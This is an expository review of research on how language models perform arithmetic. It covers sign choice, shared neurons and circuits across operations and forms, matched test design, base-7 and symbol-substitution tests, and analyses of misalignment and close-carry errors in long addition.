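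After instruction tuning, the models scored between 88% and 100%. Jobanputra and colleagues suspect that the tuning data made the difference. They could check the data for OLMo-2, and it does contain subtractions with negative results. However, the tuned models could write up to 500 tokens instead of 20, which is enough to show working, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better direct answers. Either way, a pretrained model's failure is weak evidence about the assistant built from it.

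### Choosing the sign

A negative answer begins with its minus sign, so the model has to choose the sign before it writes any digits. Jobanputra and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from a model's final-layer activations whether the result should be positive or negative. The probes were right 100% of the time for Gemma-2-9B, 99.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and 100% for Qwen3-8B, and more than 99% of the time with longer numbers. The researchers infer that the models represent the sign internally but often fail to write it.

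The probe results don't fully support this inference. The result of a − b is negative exactly when a is smaller than b, so comparing the operands gives the sign without calculating a − b. If the activations represent the sizes of 3 and 8, a linear probe can make the comparison itself by giving one number a positive weight and the other a negative weight. As a control, researchers could train the same kind of probe on additions. If it could tell 3 + 8 from 8 + 3 equally well, it would be detecting which operand is larger, which doesn't affect the sign of a sum. Even if a model represents the sign of the result, it might not use it when writing the answer. To find out, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the written sign changes.

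In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) made such changes in other models and on harder mathematics. Their five models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, worked out determinants of 4 × 4 matrices and integrals, writing out every step. One wrong sign can spoil an otherwise correct calculation of this kind. The models wrongly wrote a minus 1,037 times and a plus 491 times, so they produced too many minus signs rather than too few. On 48 plain subtractions each, the same models got 237 of 240 answers right. Language models therefore have no general tendency to drop minus signs.

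Agarwal and colleagues traced the choice of sign mainly to the last quarter of the layers. In Qwen-2.5-72B, two late layers push towards a minus whichever sign the model writes, and a layer between them counteracts this when the model writes a plus. In the integration problems, subtracting a "minus" direction from the activations changed 21 of 26 wrong minus signs in Llama-3.3-70B, but also all 24 correct ones the researchers tested. The direction therefore affects whether the model writes a minus, regardless of whether a minus is correct. In Phi-4, the same method changed only 4 of 108 wrong minus signs. A late step can thus put the wrong sign on a correctly calculated number, but how easily researchers can reverse it depends on the model.

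### One mechanism or several

A model may carry out two operations differently even if it scores equally well on both, and a change that helps a network with one operation may not help with another. Kreitner and colleagues trained small models in which a single token represents each number. When the representation of a number b also included 1/b, the model produced nearly all of a quotient's significant digits correctly before its first error, compared with about a third without 1/b. Dividing by b is the same as multiplying by 1/b, so including 1/b removes a step that only division needs. Representing numbers as positions on circles makes addition simple but not multiplication.

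Other steps are common to all operations, since a network always has to bring the operands and the operator together. Baeumel and colleagues studied this in GPT-NeoX-20B with pairs of prompts that differ in one element, such as 78 + 62 and 78 − 62 (the operator) or 78 + 62 and 78 + 93 (the second operand). They applied activation patching to the attention heads at the last token, one layer at a time. When the prompts differed in the operator, patching layer 14 lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%. They conclude that attention heads in layers 12 to 19 bring both operand and operator information to the last position.

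They also translated the network's intermediate states into the tokens it would produce if it stopped there. In problems with larger numbers, the plus sign reliably appeared at layer 37 and the minus sign at layer 30, although the operator had already affected the answer at layer 14. The gap between layers 30 and 37 is also weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because the correct answers to both operations emerged at about the same depth, from layer 35 onwards.

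A drop in the probability of the correct answer shows that the operator information matters, but the drop could also come from disrupting the network. The evidence is stronger if the network applies the new operator to the old operands. Cheng and colleagues saw this in their word problems, where copying activations from an addition into 11 − 7 made 18 more probable. But a model that can use each operator alone may still be unable to combine them. GPT-NeoX-20B scored no more than 12% on problems with three numbers, such as 75 + 16 − 48.

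The neurons that produce the answer's digits seem to differ more between operations. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons of Llama-3-8B by how well their activations distinguish calculations on single digits, such as 7 + 1 in the units column. The top 100 neurons for addition and the top 100 for subtraction overlapped by 19% for the units, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds. Each layer has thousands of neurons, so this is more overlap than expected by chance, but most of the top neurons were different. Llama-3-8B scored perfectly on both operations in this study, so its scores did not reveal the difference.

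### The same operation in symbols, words and code

A model's accuracy can also depend on the form of the problem. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested Llama-3-8B on 2,520 multiplications in three forms. The model got 75% right in symbols, 97% as Python code and 65% as word problems. They asked whether the model uses different neurons for each form, or the same neurons with varying success.

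They examined three Llama-3 models without instruction tuning. For each operation and each form, they ranked the later MLP neurons by how much the answer changed when a neuron's activation was replaced with one from another problem. They then selected the neurons that ranked highly in all three forms. For addition and subtraction, keeping about 100 to 500 neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the performance, even with the other late MLP neurons set to their average activations. For multiplication and division, performance recovered more slowly as they kept more neurons.

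Next, they took problems that a model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications. For division, copying from word problems to symbols corrected about 90%, while copying from code gave less stable results. Copying activations from the same number of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

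Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model computes in largely the same way in all three forms. But the copied activations came from the last position in later layers of the successful run, where a probe can already read the right answer. The copying may therefore have passed on a finished result. If so, the experiment shows that the model uses the same neurons to output its answer in each form, but not how it calculates that answer.

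The neurons' roles also matched only partly. Naganna and colleagues classified each shared neuron by the numerical patterns it responds to, such as a range of results or a certain remainder. In Llama-3-8B, 54% of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same classification in all three forms, compared with 20% to 25% for the other operations. Shuffling the labels at random gave about 5% or less, so the agreement is above chance.

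For each form, they trained one probe on all four operations together, and in Llama-3-8B these probes recovered the correct answer 92 to 97% of the time. The model may therefore represent the final answer in the same way for all four operations, even if it computes that answer by different steps.

### Arithmetic and language

Arithmetic as a whole might also rely on the same components as grammar. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, looked for this overlap in five models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the models' circuits for ten tasks. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour on a task. Some tasks were calculations such as 2 × 1 + 3, in numerals or in words. Another was to write such an expression in words without calculating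 it. The language tasks included choosing between "is" and "are".

For each task, they kept the 2.5% of connections that mattered most and replaced the signals on all the others with signals from a different problem. They then measured circuit faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remained. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that nothing remains, although scores can fall slightly outside this range. They also tried each circuit on the other tasks. These are some of the scores for Qwen3-8B:

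| Circuit found for | Calculating in numerals | Calculating in words | Spelling out | "is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating in numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Calculating in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| "is" or "are" | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuits for calculating in numerals and in words are nearly interchangeable, which agrees with Naganna and colleagues' finding of shared neurons. Neither circuit works for choosing between "is" and "are". Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language circuits are largely separate, but the separation is weaker in the other direction, since the circuit for choosing between "is" and "are" scores 0.24 on calculating in numerals, 40% of the arithmetic circuit's own score.

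The circuit for spelling out scores even higher, at 0.48, although its own task requires no calculation. Much of the calculation circuit may therefore read numbers and move them to the right position. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the fixed limit of 2.5% leaves unnecessary connections in the spelling circuit. When they instead used the smallest circuit that reached 0.85 on its own task, the spelling circuit did less well on the other tasks.

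The calculation problems had three numbers each and drew on addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each circuit had to cover all three operations, so the study can't show whether, for example, addition and multiplication share a mechanism.

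## Designing tests that isolate one arithmetic skill

Even within a single operation, problems differ in several ways at once. A model that gets 416 + 245 right and 83,907 + 6,095 wrong may have trouble with longer numbers, with carries, with zeros, or with operands of unequal length. To find out which, a tester can change one feature of a problem and keep the rest as similar as possible. The table shows such changes to 416 + 245 = 661, which has one carry, from the units to the tens.

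| Feature changed | Problem | Answer | What extra errors here would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry removed | 412 + 245 | 657 | The model carries when it shouldn't |
| Carry continues into the hundreds | 456 + 245 | 701 | The model has trouble passing a carry on |
| Zero added | 406 + 245 | 651 | Zeros cause trouble |
| Operands swapped | 245 + 416 | 661 | The model treats the two operands differently |
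| Layout | 0416 + 0245 | 0661 | The model relies on where a digit stands in the text |
| Length | 3416 + 2245 | 5661 | An extra column causes trouble even without a new carry |
| Symbols | hde + ahv | eed | The model relies on familiar digits |
| Number base | 416 + 245 in base 7 | 664 | The model carries at ten out of habit |

In the row with letters, u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stand for the digits 0 to 9, a code that Yan, Lu and colleagues use in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025). In base 7, a column carries when it reaches seven. The units digits 6 and 5 make eleven, which is one seven and 4 left over, so the answer ends in 4 and 1 is carried. Including the carry, the other two columns each come to 6, so the correct answer is 664. A model that ignores the base and adds in base 10 will answer 661.

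Some contrasts need an additional problem to be clear. In 456 + 245 = 701, the tens digits sum to 9 and the units digits produce a carry. In 452 + 245 = 697, the tens digits also sum to 9, but there is no carry. A model that fails only on the first problem has trouble with the carry, while a model that fails on both may have trouble with tens digits that sum to 9.

A tester needs hundreds of such pairs and should compare the answers pair by pair. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 problems right both with a carry and without one. If its mistakes are on the same ten pairs, the carry made no difference. If they are on twenty different pairs, the carry may have helped with some numbers and hurt with others, or the model may give different answers on different tries. Repeating the unchanged problems would show how much of the difference within pairs is due to chance.

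It is also hard to change only one feature of a problem at a time. Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so 416 is one token but 3416 becomes 341|6. If the model does worse on 3416 + 2245 than on a three-digit problem, the cause could be the extra column or the way the numbers are split into tokens. Writing 3,416 with a comma, as Singh and Strouse do, would help distinguish these causes.

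### Layout, length and carries

In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) applies this design to very small transformers, most of them with a single layer. The models learned from all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, in a fixed format such as 49+07=056. These sums contain all 200 cases that can arise in a column, which are the 100 pairs of digits with and without an incoming carry. So if a model fails on three-digit numbers, an unseen pair of digits isn't the reason.

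Shintani shows why hiding a random part of the data during training, the usual way to test a model on new problems, reveals little here. A simple program that only looks up column cases it has already seen scores 100% on a hidden random fifth of the two-digit sums, because the remaining sums contain all the cases it needs. When the hidden sums are those with certain pairs of units digits, the program scores 0%. If it can also swap the operands, so that having seen 3 + 8 covers 8 + 3, it scores 85%.

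Shintani therefore uses five sets of problems that become harder one step at a time:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the training format) | 49+07=056 |
| Layout only | 049+007=0056 |
| Real three-digit numbers, no carry into the hundreds | 241+320=0561 |
| A carry into the hundreds | 289+173=0462 |
| A carry into the thousands | 782+289=1071 |

The basic model got 92% of the sums right in the training format, but only 0.08% when the same sums had extra zeros in front. The change in format alone was enough to cause the failure, but a tester who went straight from two-digit to three-digit numbers would have blamed the larger numbers.

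Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the sums with extra zeros to 44%, though the model had practised these same sums by then. The model still got none of the real three-digit sums right. Shintani's explanation is that two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, so the hundreds digit of every training answer was 0 or 1, and it was 1 exactly when there was a carry from the tens. The model seems to have learned to write only the carry in that position, so for 241 + 320 it would write 0 instead of 5.

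To check this, Shintani added training examples aimed at the hundreds digit. On three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, the share of answers with the first two digits right rose from almost zero to 69%. The share of fully correct answers rose only to 3.3%, because the model now got the last two digits wrong. Repeating the same amount of existing training data had almost no effect on either figure. In a later round, examples that taught the last two digits together with the correct first two raised full accuracy to 54%, compared with 31% for a model given the same amount of other data.

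A single accuracy score would have risen only from 0% to 3.3% and would not have shown the large improvement in the first two digits. These models are far smaller than any commercial one, and Shintani doesn't trace the weights to confirm what the hundreds position does. Larger models may fail in a different order, but the same five sets can test them too.

### A measure of how much work a multiplication takes

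A benchmark from 2026 applies matched design to multiplication on a larger scale. Its 10,000 items follow digit templates, which fix how many digits the numbers have and how many of those are zeros. The same problems appear as numerals and as number words, in text, images and audio. In separate checks, the models perceived the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every medium, so misreading explains few of the wrong products.

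To compare problems of different sizes, the benchmark's designers define the arithmetic load C. If the operands have n and m digits, of which s and t are not zero, then

C = (n + m)(s + t)

For 47 × 36, this gives C = (2 + 2)(2 + 2) = 16. For 4317 × 3526 it gives 8 × 8 = 64, but for 4007 × 3006 it gives only 8 × 4 = 32, because four of the eight digits are zeros, which need no multiplication. Multiplying digit by digit takes s × t products of non-zero digits, which is never more than C/4. For 47 × 36 it equals C/4, which is 4.

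The load is only a rough measure. It leaves out carries, so 11 × 12 and 98 × 87 both have a load of 16. It also leaves out shortcuts, so 99 × 99 has the same load even though one can work it out as 100 × 99 − 99.

The designers then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the load into a probability of a correct answer:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁C))

Here β₀ sets how well a model does on the easiest problems, and β₁, which is negative, sets how quickly its accuracy falls as C rises. The probability of a correct answer is 50% where C = −β₀/β₁. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with numerals in text, β₀ is 6.79 and β₁ is −0.127, so the 50% point is at about C = 53. According to the curve, this model gets 47 × 36 right about 99% of the time, 4007 × 3006 about 94%, and 4317 × 3526 about 21%. The last two problems have operands of the same length, so recording only length would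 hide the difference in difficulty.

These are the 50% points for four models:

| Model | Numerals, text | Words, text | Numerals, image | Words, image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.4 | 52.6 | 52.9 | 52.6 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 66.9 | 60.6 | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.9 | 65.3 | 61.9 | 50.8 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.2 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 74.3 | – |

The form of the problem hardly matters for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B, but Grok 4.20 does much worse with number words in an image than with numerals in text. It may read the words correctly when it only has to read them, but make mistakes when it also has to multiply.

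The 50% point also doesn't show how steeply accuracy falls as the load increases. With numerals in text, GPT-5.4 has a lower 50% point than Qwen3-VL-235B, but its fitted curve gives higher accuracy at a load of 40 (99% compared with 96%) and lower accuracy at a load of 100 (less than 1% compared with 8%). Most of the fitted curves account for about half or more of the variation in whether answers are right, so features other than the load matter too.

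Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100. When the designers gave it harder problems, it began to fail at a load of around 360, for example on 1632178320 × 5683473970. But it wrote at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models and took over an hour for each form of the test, while they took minutes. Much of the gap between 53 and 360 may come from writing out more steps, so the gap doesn't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at multiplying without them.

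Later models do well on large products too. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, uses seven multiplications from 12 × 12 up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, which has a load of 324. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 scored 35 out of 35, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30. In May 2025, no model had solved the largest problem. Because the test has only seven problems, and the largest uses digits in sequence, some of the answers may have appeared in the models' training text. Randomly chosen numbers with the same loads would rule this out.

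### Swapped operands

If a model has a general rule for addition, it should give the same answer to A + B and B + A. Yan and colleagues tested this on 50,000 pairs of problems with numbers of up to 20 digits, in prompts that asked for step-by-step working. Each model answered every problem ten times. They counted a pair as a violation if the model got one order right and the other wrong, either in at least five of the ten tries or in all ten. Here are the counts with a moderate amount of randomness in the models' answers (a temperature of 0.7):

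| Model | Violations in at least 5 of 10 tries | Violations in all 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,232 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,961 | 151 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 812 | 25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5,086 | 1,771 |

The counts only partly support Yan and colleagues' conclusion that such violations reflect a flawed understanding of addition rather than random noise. Llama-3.1-8B gets just 43% of the sums right overall, and a model this unreliable will often get one order right and the other wrong by chance. Its violations almost disappear under the stricter criterion. Measuring the effect of order itself would require comparing these counts with the disagreement between two batches of answers to the same problem in the same order.

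Llama-3.3-70B got 1,771 pairs right in one order and wrong in the other every time. Chance is a poor explanation for this, so order mattered for those pairs. They are 3.5% of the pairs, though, so the model could still be using one procedure for most sums and making mistakes at a step that depends on which number comes first.

Passing the test is not good evidence that a model can add, either. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024) describes models trained on examples showing that the operands can be swapped, both for "+" and for the sign "⊕". With 3,000 examples, the models memorised them but did poorly on new ones, and with 10,000 to 20,000 they were right more than 99% of the time. They did no better with "+" than with "⊕", which suggests that they learned the two expressions were equal without calculating either one.

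### Unfamiliar and misleading symbols

Column addition works the same way whatever the digits look like. Yan and colleagues replaced the digits with the letters in the code above. Their prompt listed the sum of every pair of letters, such as v + v = du (5 + 5 = 10), described how to add in columns and carry, and gave two worked examples. The models did far worse than with ordinary digits:

| Model | Ordinary digits | Letters |
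|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2% | 27.2% |

They take this as evidence that the models match familiar patterns of digits and have not learned an abstract rule.

A second experiment gives a very different picture of two of these models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, also replaced the digits, and the signs "+" and "=" as well. They used the same five additions throughout, with numbers of three to five digits, and varied only what the symbols meant in ordinary language. In one prompt, a table of symbols turned 34825 + 6071 = into "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The correct response is 40896, either in digits or in the new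 symbols. The table shows the percentage of correct sums, with 50 responses behind each figure:

| Model | Meaningless letters | Random words | A statement | A request for a longer text | A one-word question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 90 | 82 | 60 | 40 |
| o1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96 | 90 | 82 | 60 | 40 |

(GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 have identical scores in four of the five columns, which may be a coincidence or an error in the published figures.)

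With meaningless letters in place of digits, GPT-4o got 94% right in this test and DeepSeek-V3 got 100%, compared with about 10% and 16% in the test by Yan and colleagues. The numbers in this test were much shorter, and the prompt gave the digit for each symbol, so a model could translate the problem back into digits and add as usual. Unfamiliar symbols alone therefore don't prevent these two models from adding correctly.

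Meaningful sentences lowered the scores, even though the sums stayed the same. GPT-4o always recognised that it had to calculate, yet it got only 40% of the sums right with one-word questions. It may have taken "answer in one word" as an instruction and written less working. De Leeuw and colleagues acknowledge that such phrases could affect the results. They also conclude that language models have no genuine capacity to reason, which this experiment can't establish. OpenAI's o1 scored at least 94% in every column, though each column is based on only five sentences.

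### Addition and multiplication in base 7

Changing the base keeps the familiar digits but changes when a column carries. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight reasoning models, which write long working before they answer, on problems with one to ten digits in base 7 and base 10. The base 7 prompt for addition included the rules that digits run from 0 to 6 and that a sum of 7 or more carries. Each model had 32 tries at each of 50 problems for every combination of base, operation and length.

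In base 10, every model solved every addition problem at least once. In base 7, the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, got only 8% of the three-digit additions right on the first try, but solved 98% of them at least once in 32 tries. Guessing can't explain this, since a three-digit sum in base 7 has several hundred possible values. If the model had an 8% chance of success on each try at each problem, it would solve about 93% of them within 32 tries. So the low first-try score is consistent with a model that has a workable method but usually makes an error when carrying it out.

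The same model never succeeded at base 7 multiplication with seven or more digits. It may have no workable method, or its method may take too many steps. Liu and colleagues capped responses at 10,240 tokens, and responses to base 7 multiplications averaged 7,391, so the limit may have cut off some attempts before they reached an answer.

A correct answer in base 7 doesn't reveal the procedure either. A model can carry at seven in each column, or it can convert the numbers to base 10, add them and convert the sum back. For the problem in the first table, the conversion method turns 416 and 245 into 209 and 131, adds them to get 340, and writes 340 in base 7 as 664. Only the model's written steps or the network's activations could show which method it used.

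### A missing rule or a harder task

A model may fail with strange symbols simply because the task is harder. An adult who can add in columns would be slow at hde + ahv and would make mistakes on a 20-letter version, but this wouldn't mean that they don't know how to add. Each column now requires looking up a sum in a list, and the chance of at least one error grows with the number of columns. If a model gets each column right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get 73% of three-digit sums right but only 21% of 15-digit sums.

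The results by length fit this well. Even after Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B further on sums written in letters, it failed on long ones. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 97% with up to three digits, but it was 23% with seven to nine digits and zero with thirteen or more. The advantage of some models that write long working also fits, although the thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 10.8% with letters, against 9.3% for the ordinary version.

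One of their experiments is harder to explain by difficulty alone. They gave the ordinary digits new meanings, so that 0 might stand for 1. The steps are the same as with letters, yet on numbers of up to three digits Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.3%, compared with 55% for letters in the same experiment. The digits' usual meanings must have interfered. This shows that the model's way of adding depends heavily on familiar digits, but the model may still have a rule, since people also find it hard to ignore a symbol's usual meaning.

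Success with new symbols is therefore better evidence than failure. If a model adds long numbers correctly in an unfamiliar code, and its training text can't have contained the answers, it must be applying some general method, at least in its written working. To interpret a failure, a tester should first measure the separate steps, for instance by asking for e + v, or for d + h with a carry of d. A model that gets 99% of single columns right should get about 86% of 15-digit sums right if it only makes occasional slips. If it scores far lower, it probably has trouble keeping the columns in order or passing carries between them.

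## Reading the procedure from the errors

A wrong answer can reveal more about a procedure than a right one, because correct procedures all give the same answer, while faulty ones often go wrong in different ways. Researchers first used this idea to study schoolchildren. *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (Brown and Burton, 1978) describes a computer system that models a pupil's misconceptions, or "bugs", to explain the pupil's mistakes.

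*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a pupil who answers 328 + 917 with 1345 instead of 1245. In the units, 8 + 7 is 15, so the pupil writes 5 and carries 1. In the tens, 2 + 1 + 1 is 4. The pupil then adds the same 1 again in the hundreds, where 3 + 9 + 1 is 13. A child who keeps track of carries on their fingers could do this by forgetting to fold the finger back. If this is the bug, the pupil should get 41 + 9 right, because there is no third column, and should answer 156 + 327 with 583 instead of 483.

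A second pupil in the report, whose mistakes seemed random, wrote down the carry and dropped the units digit whenever a column came to 10 or more. For 2975 + 1828, the columns from right to left come to 13, 9, 17 and 3, so the pupil answered 3191. The sum came from a word problem that the pupil had set up correctly, but the teacher saw only the answer and concluded that the pupil had trouble with word problems too.

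*Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) says that a pupil has a bug only if one faulty procedure produces all the pupil's answers on an entire test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones. It distinguishes bugs from slips, in which people do something they didn't intend. Many errors don't meet this strict standard for a bug. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that programs that diagnose bugs failed with about half of the children they analysed.

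Language models' errors in long sums look more like slips than bugs, since the same model gets most carries right and some wrong. Researchers can't predict each wrong answer exactly, so they look at where errors occur most often.

### Shifted numbers and close carries

The largest study of this kind is Google's *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026). It used 100 addition problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits, each adding two random numbers of that length. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." The marking was lenient, ignoring commas and accepting a response if any number in it was the correct sum.

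As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro when it could run code. It still made some errors, because it didn't always use the code or copy the result correctly. Without code, two types of error accounted for most of the wrong answers.

In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted left or right. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011. If the first number shifts one place to the left, the sum becomes 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues count a response as misaligned if its first six digits match those of a shifted sum, in this case 567900. They check shifts of up to ten places in either direction and exclude responses that only repeat one of the two numbers. A random wrong answer would have about a 0.002% chance of being counted as misaligned.

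Close-carry errors occur next to a column whose total, including any carry into it, is 9 or 10. To detect them, the researchers compare the response with the correct sum from left to right and stop at the first wrong digit. The response has a close-carry error if that digit is 1 too high and the column to its right totals 9, or if it is 1 too low and that column totals 10. In 10 + 19 = 29, the units total 9, so any answer from 30 to 39 counts. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units total 10, so any answer from 20 to 29 counts.

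About one column in five totals 9 or 10. Next to such a column, only one of the nine possible wrong digits counts as a close-carry error, so a random first wrong digit would be a close-carry error only about 2% of the time.

The table shows the share of each model's wrong answers that fit either type, the number of digits in a token, and the most common shift in misaligned answers. GPT-5 has no entry in the last column because the other models nearly always shifted in the same direction and it did not.

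| Model | Errors explained | Digits per token | Most common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close-carry errors, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's were misalignments. More than a third of GPT-5's errors fit neither type. Some models also often wrote answers that were far too long, sometimes by thousands of digits.

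Bie and colleagues' prompt rules out only visible working, and they don't state whether hidden reasoning was on or how much they allowed. Hidden reasoning could matter a great deal, since more reasoning made GPT-5 much more accurate at addition and subtraction in tests by Kreitner and colleagues. It also affects how to interpret the errors, because a shifted number could result from a mistake in copying digits into hidden working or from a mistake within a single forward pass.

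The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. The closest results for later models are in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), which pools 44 kinds of number task instead of testing addition alone. On numbers longer than the usual range, GPT-5.4 scored 40.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.0%. Gemini 3 scored 63.4% with minimal thinking and 85.0% with a high thinking setting, which used 21 times as many tokens. These models still made errors on long numbers, but the scores don't show whether they made the same types of error as the earlier models.

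### How digit grouping affects errors

GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, particularly with long numbers. Like Llama 3.1, it groups digits in threes from the left, so a 30-digit number fills ten tokens exactly, while a 31-digit number leaves a single digit in an eleventh token. The extra errors occurred at the lengths that produce a short token.

Bie and colleagues checked whether other models had the same pattern by looking for regular cycles in how the misalignment rate changes with length. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also group digits in threes, had a cycle of three. The Gemini and Gemma models, which use one token per digit, did not. In both groups, the most common shifts were by one full token, which is three places in the first group and one place in the second.

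This is good evidence that grouping affects the errors, but it doesn't explain how. The two numbers in each problem had the same length, so their groups always matched one to one. It isn't clear why a short last token should make a model shift one of the numbers. A short last token also can't be the only cause of misalignment, because the models with one-digit tokens tended to misalign numbers more often overall.

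A more direct test is to change how the digits are grouped while keeping the numbers the same. Singh and Strouse did this by using commas to force grouping from the right, and accuracy improved. Loeber, in *Everything we know about LLMs doing Arithmetic*, notes that grouping from the left had led to systematic errors at certain digit positions. Errors that depend on a digit's place in a token are evidence about how the model receives the numbers, but they could occur with many different addition procedures.

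### Are the carry errors independent?

If a model repeats the same unreliable step in every column, its errors may be independent of one another. Bie and colleagues test a simple version of this idea. Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p and makes no other mistakes. In a sum with n close carries, the chance of a correct answer is then

P(correct) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, a model would correctly answer 77% of sums with five close carries and 46% of those with fifteen. The chance that it gets i close carries right and then makes its first error is p(1 − p)ⁱ. For p = 5%, this falls slowly from 5% at the first close carry to 2.4% at the fifteenth.

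The researchers chose problems with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. They left out responses with other kinds of error, set p for each model to match its overall error rate, and checked where the first error occurred. The positions often fit the formula closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B. But several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, near the right-hand end of the number.

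Because p came from the same responses, this test checks only where the errors fall. It doesn't show that the same p would work for sums with 5 or 30 close carries. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, varied the length of the problems instead. They tested four models on addition, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and also studied two other repetitive tasks. Independent errors at a constant rate didn't explain the results for any of their 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short problems and then fell faster than such errors would predict.

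One formula that fits their results reasonably well lets the error rate grow with the length N:

P(correct) = exp(−β₀ N αᴺ⁻¹)

If α is 1, the errors are independent. For example, with the invented values β₀ = 0.002 and α = 1, accuracy would fall only from 96% at 20 digits to 85% at 80 digits. Raising α to 1.03 would make it fall from 93% to 19% over the same range. Several other formulas fit about as well, so the results don't establish that this one is correct.

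Both studies can be right if errors within sums of a given length are nearly independent but the error rate rises with length. Hou and colleagues also put ten problems into each prompt and counted every kind of error, so the steeper fall in accuracy may come partly from longer responses or from misalignment.

### Looking one column ahead

The order in which a model writes its answer may explain close-carry errors. Baeumel and colleagues propose that a model produces each digit by adding the digits in that column and using only one other column, the next one to the right.

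A model that looks only one digit ahead can't distinguish 147 + 255 = 402 from 147 + 252 = 399 when it writes the first digit, because the two sums differ only in the units. It has to guess between 3 and 4. It doesn't have to guess for 147 + 293 = 440, because the tens digits sum to 13 and produce a carry whatever the units are.

When adding two numbers, such a model is unsure only if the digits in the next column sum to 9. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that it should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, or (18 + 0.5)/19, because it has to guess for one of the 19 possible digit sums. This treats all the sums as equally likely, but 9 is the most common, produced by 10 of the 100 pairs of digits. With random digits, the expected accuracy is 95%. Gemma-2-2B got 92.2% of first digits right, Mistral-7B 94.0% and Gemma-2-9B 98.8%, so the largest model did better than this account predicts.

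A sharper test used sets of 100 problems with different kinds of carry. This table shows how often the models wrote the correct hundreds digit:

| Model | Tens digits sum to 9, carry from units (246 + 155 = 401) | Tens digits sum to 9, no carry (256 + 142 = 398) | Three sets where no guess is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 68% | 75% | 96–99% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 80% | 99–100% |

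The errors occur where the account predicts them, but there are fewer than it predicts. When the tens digits sum to 9, a model that ignored the units couldn't distinguish problems with a carry from those without one. If it always guessed a carry, it would get 100% of the first kind right and 0% of the second. However often it guessed a carry, the two scores should add up to about 100%. They add up to 174% for Gemma-2-9B and 143% even for Gemma-2-2B, so these models must use the units to some extent, although not reliably.

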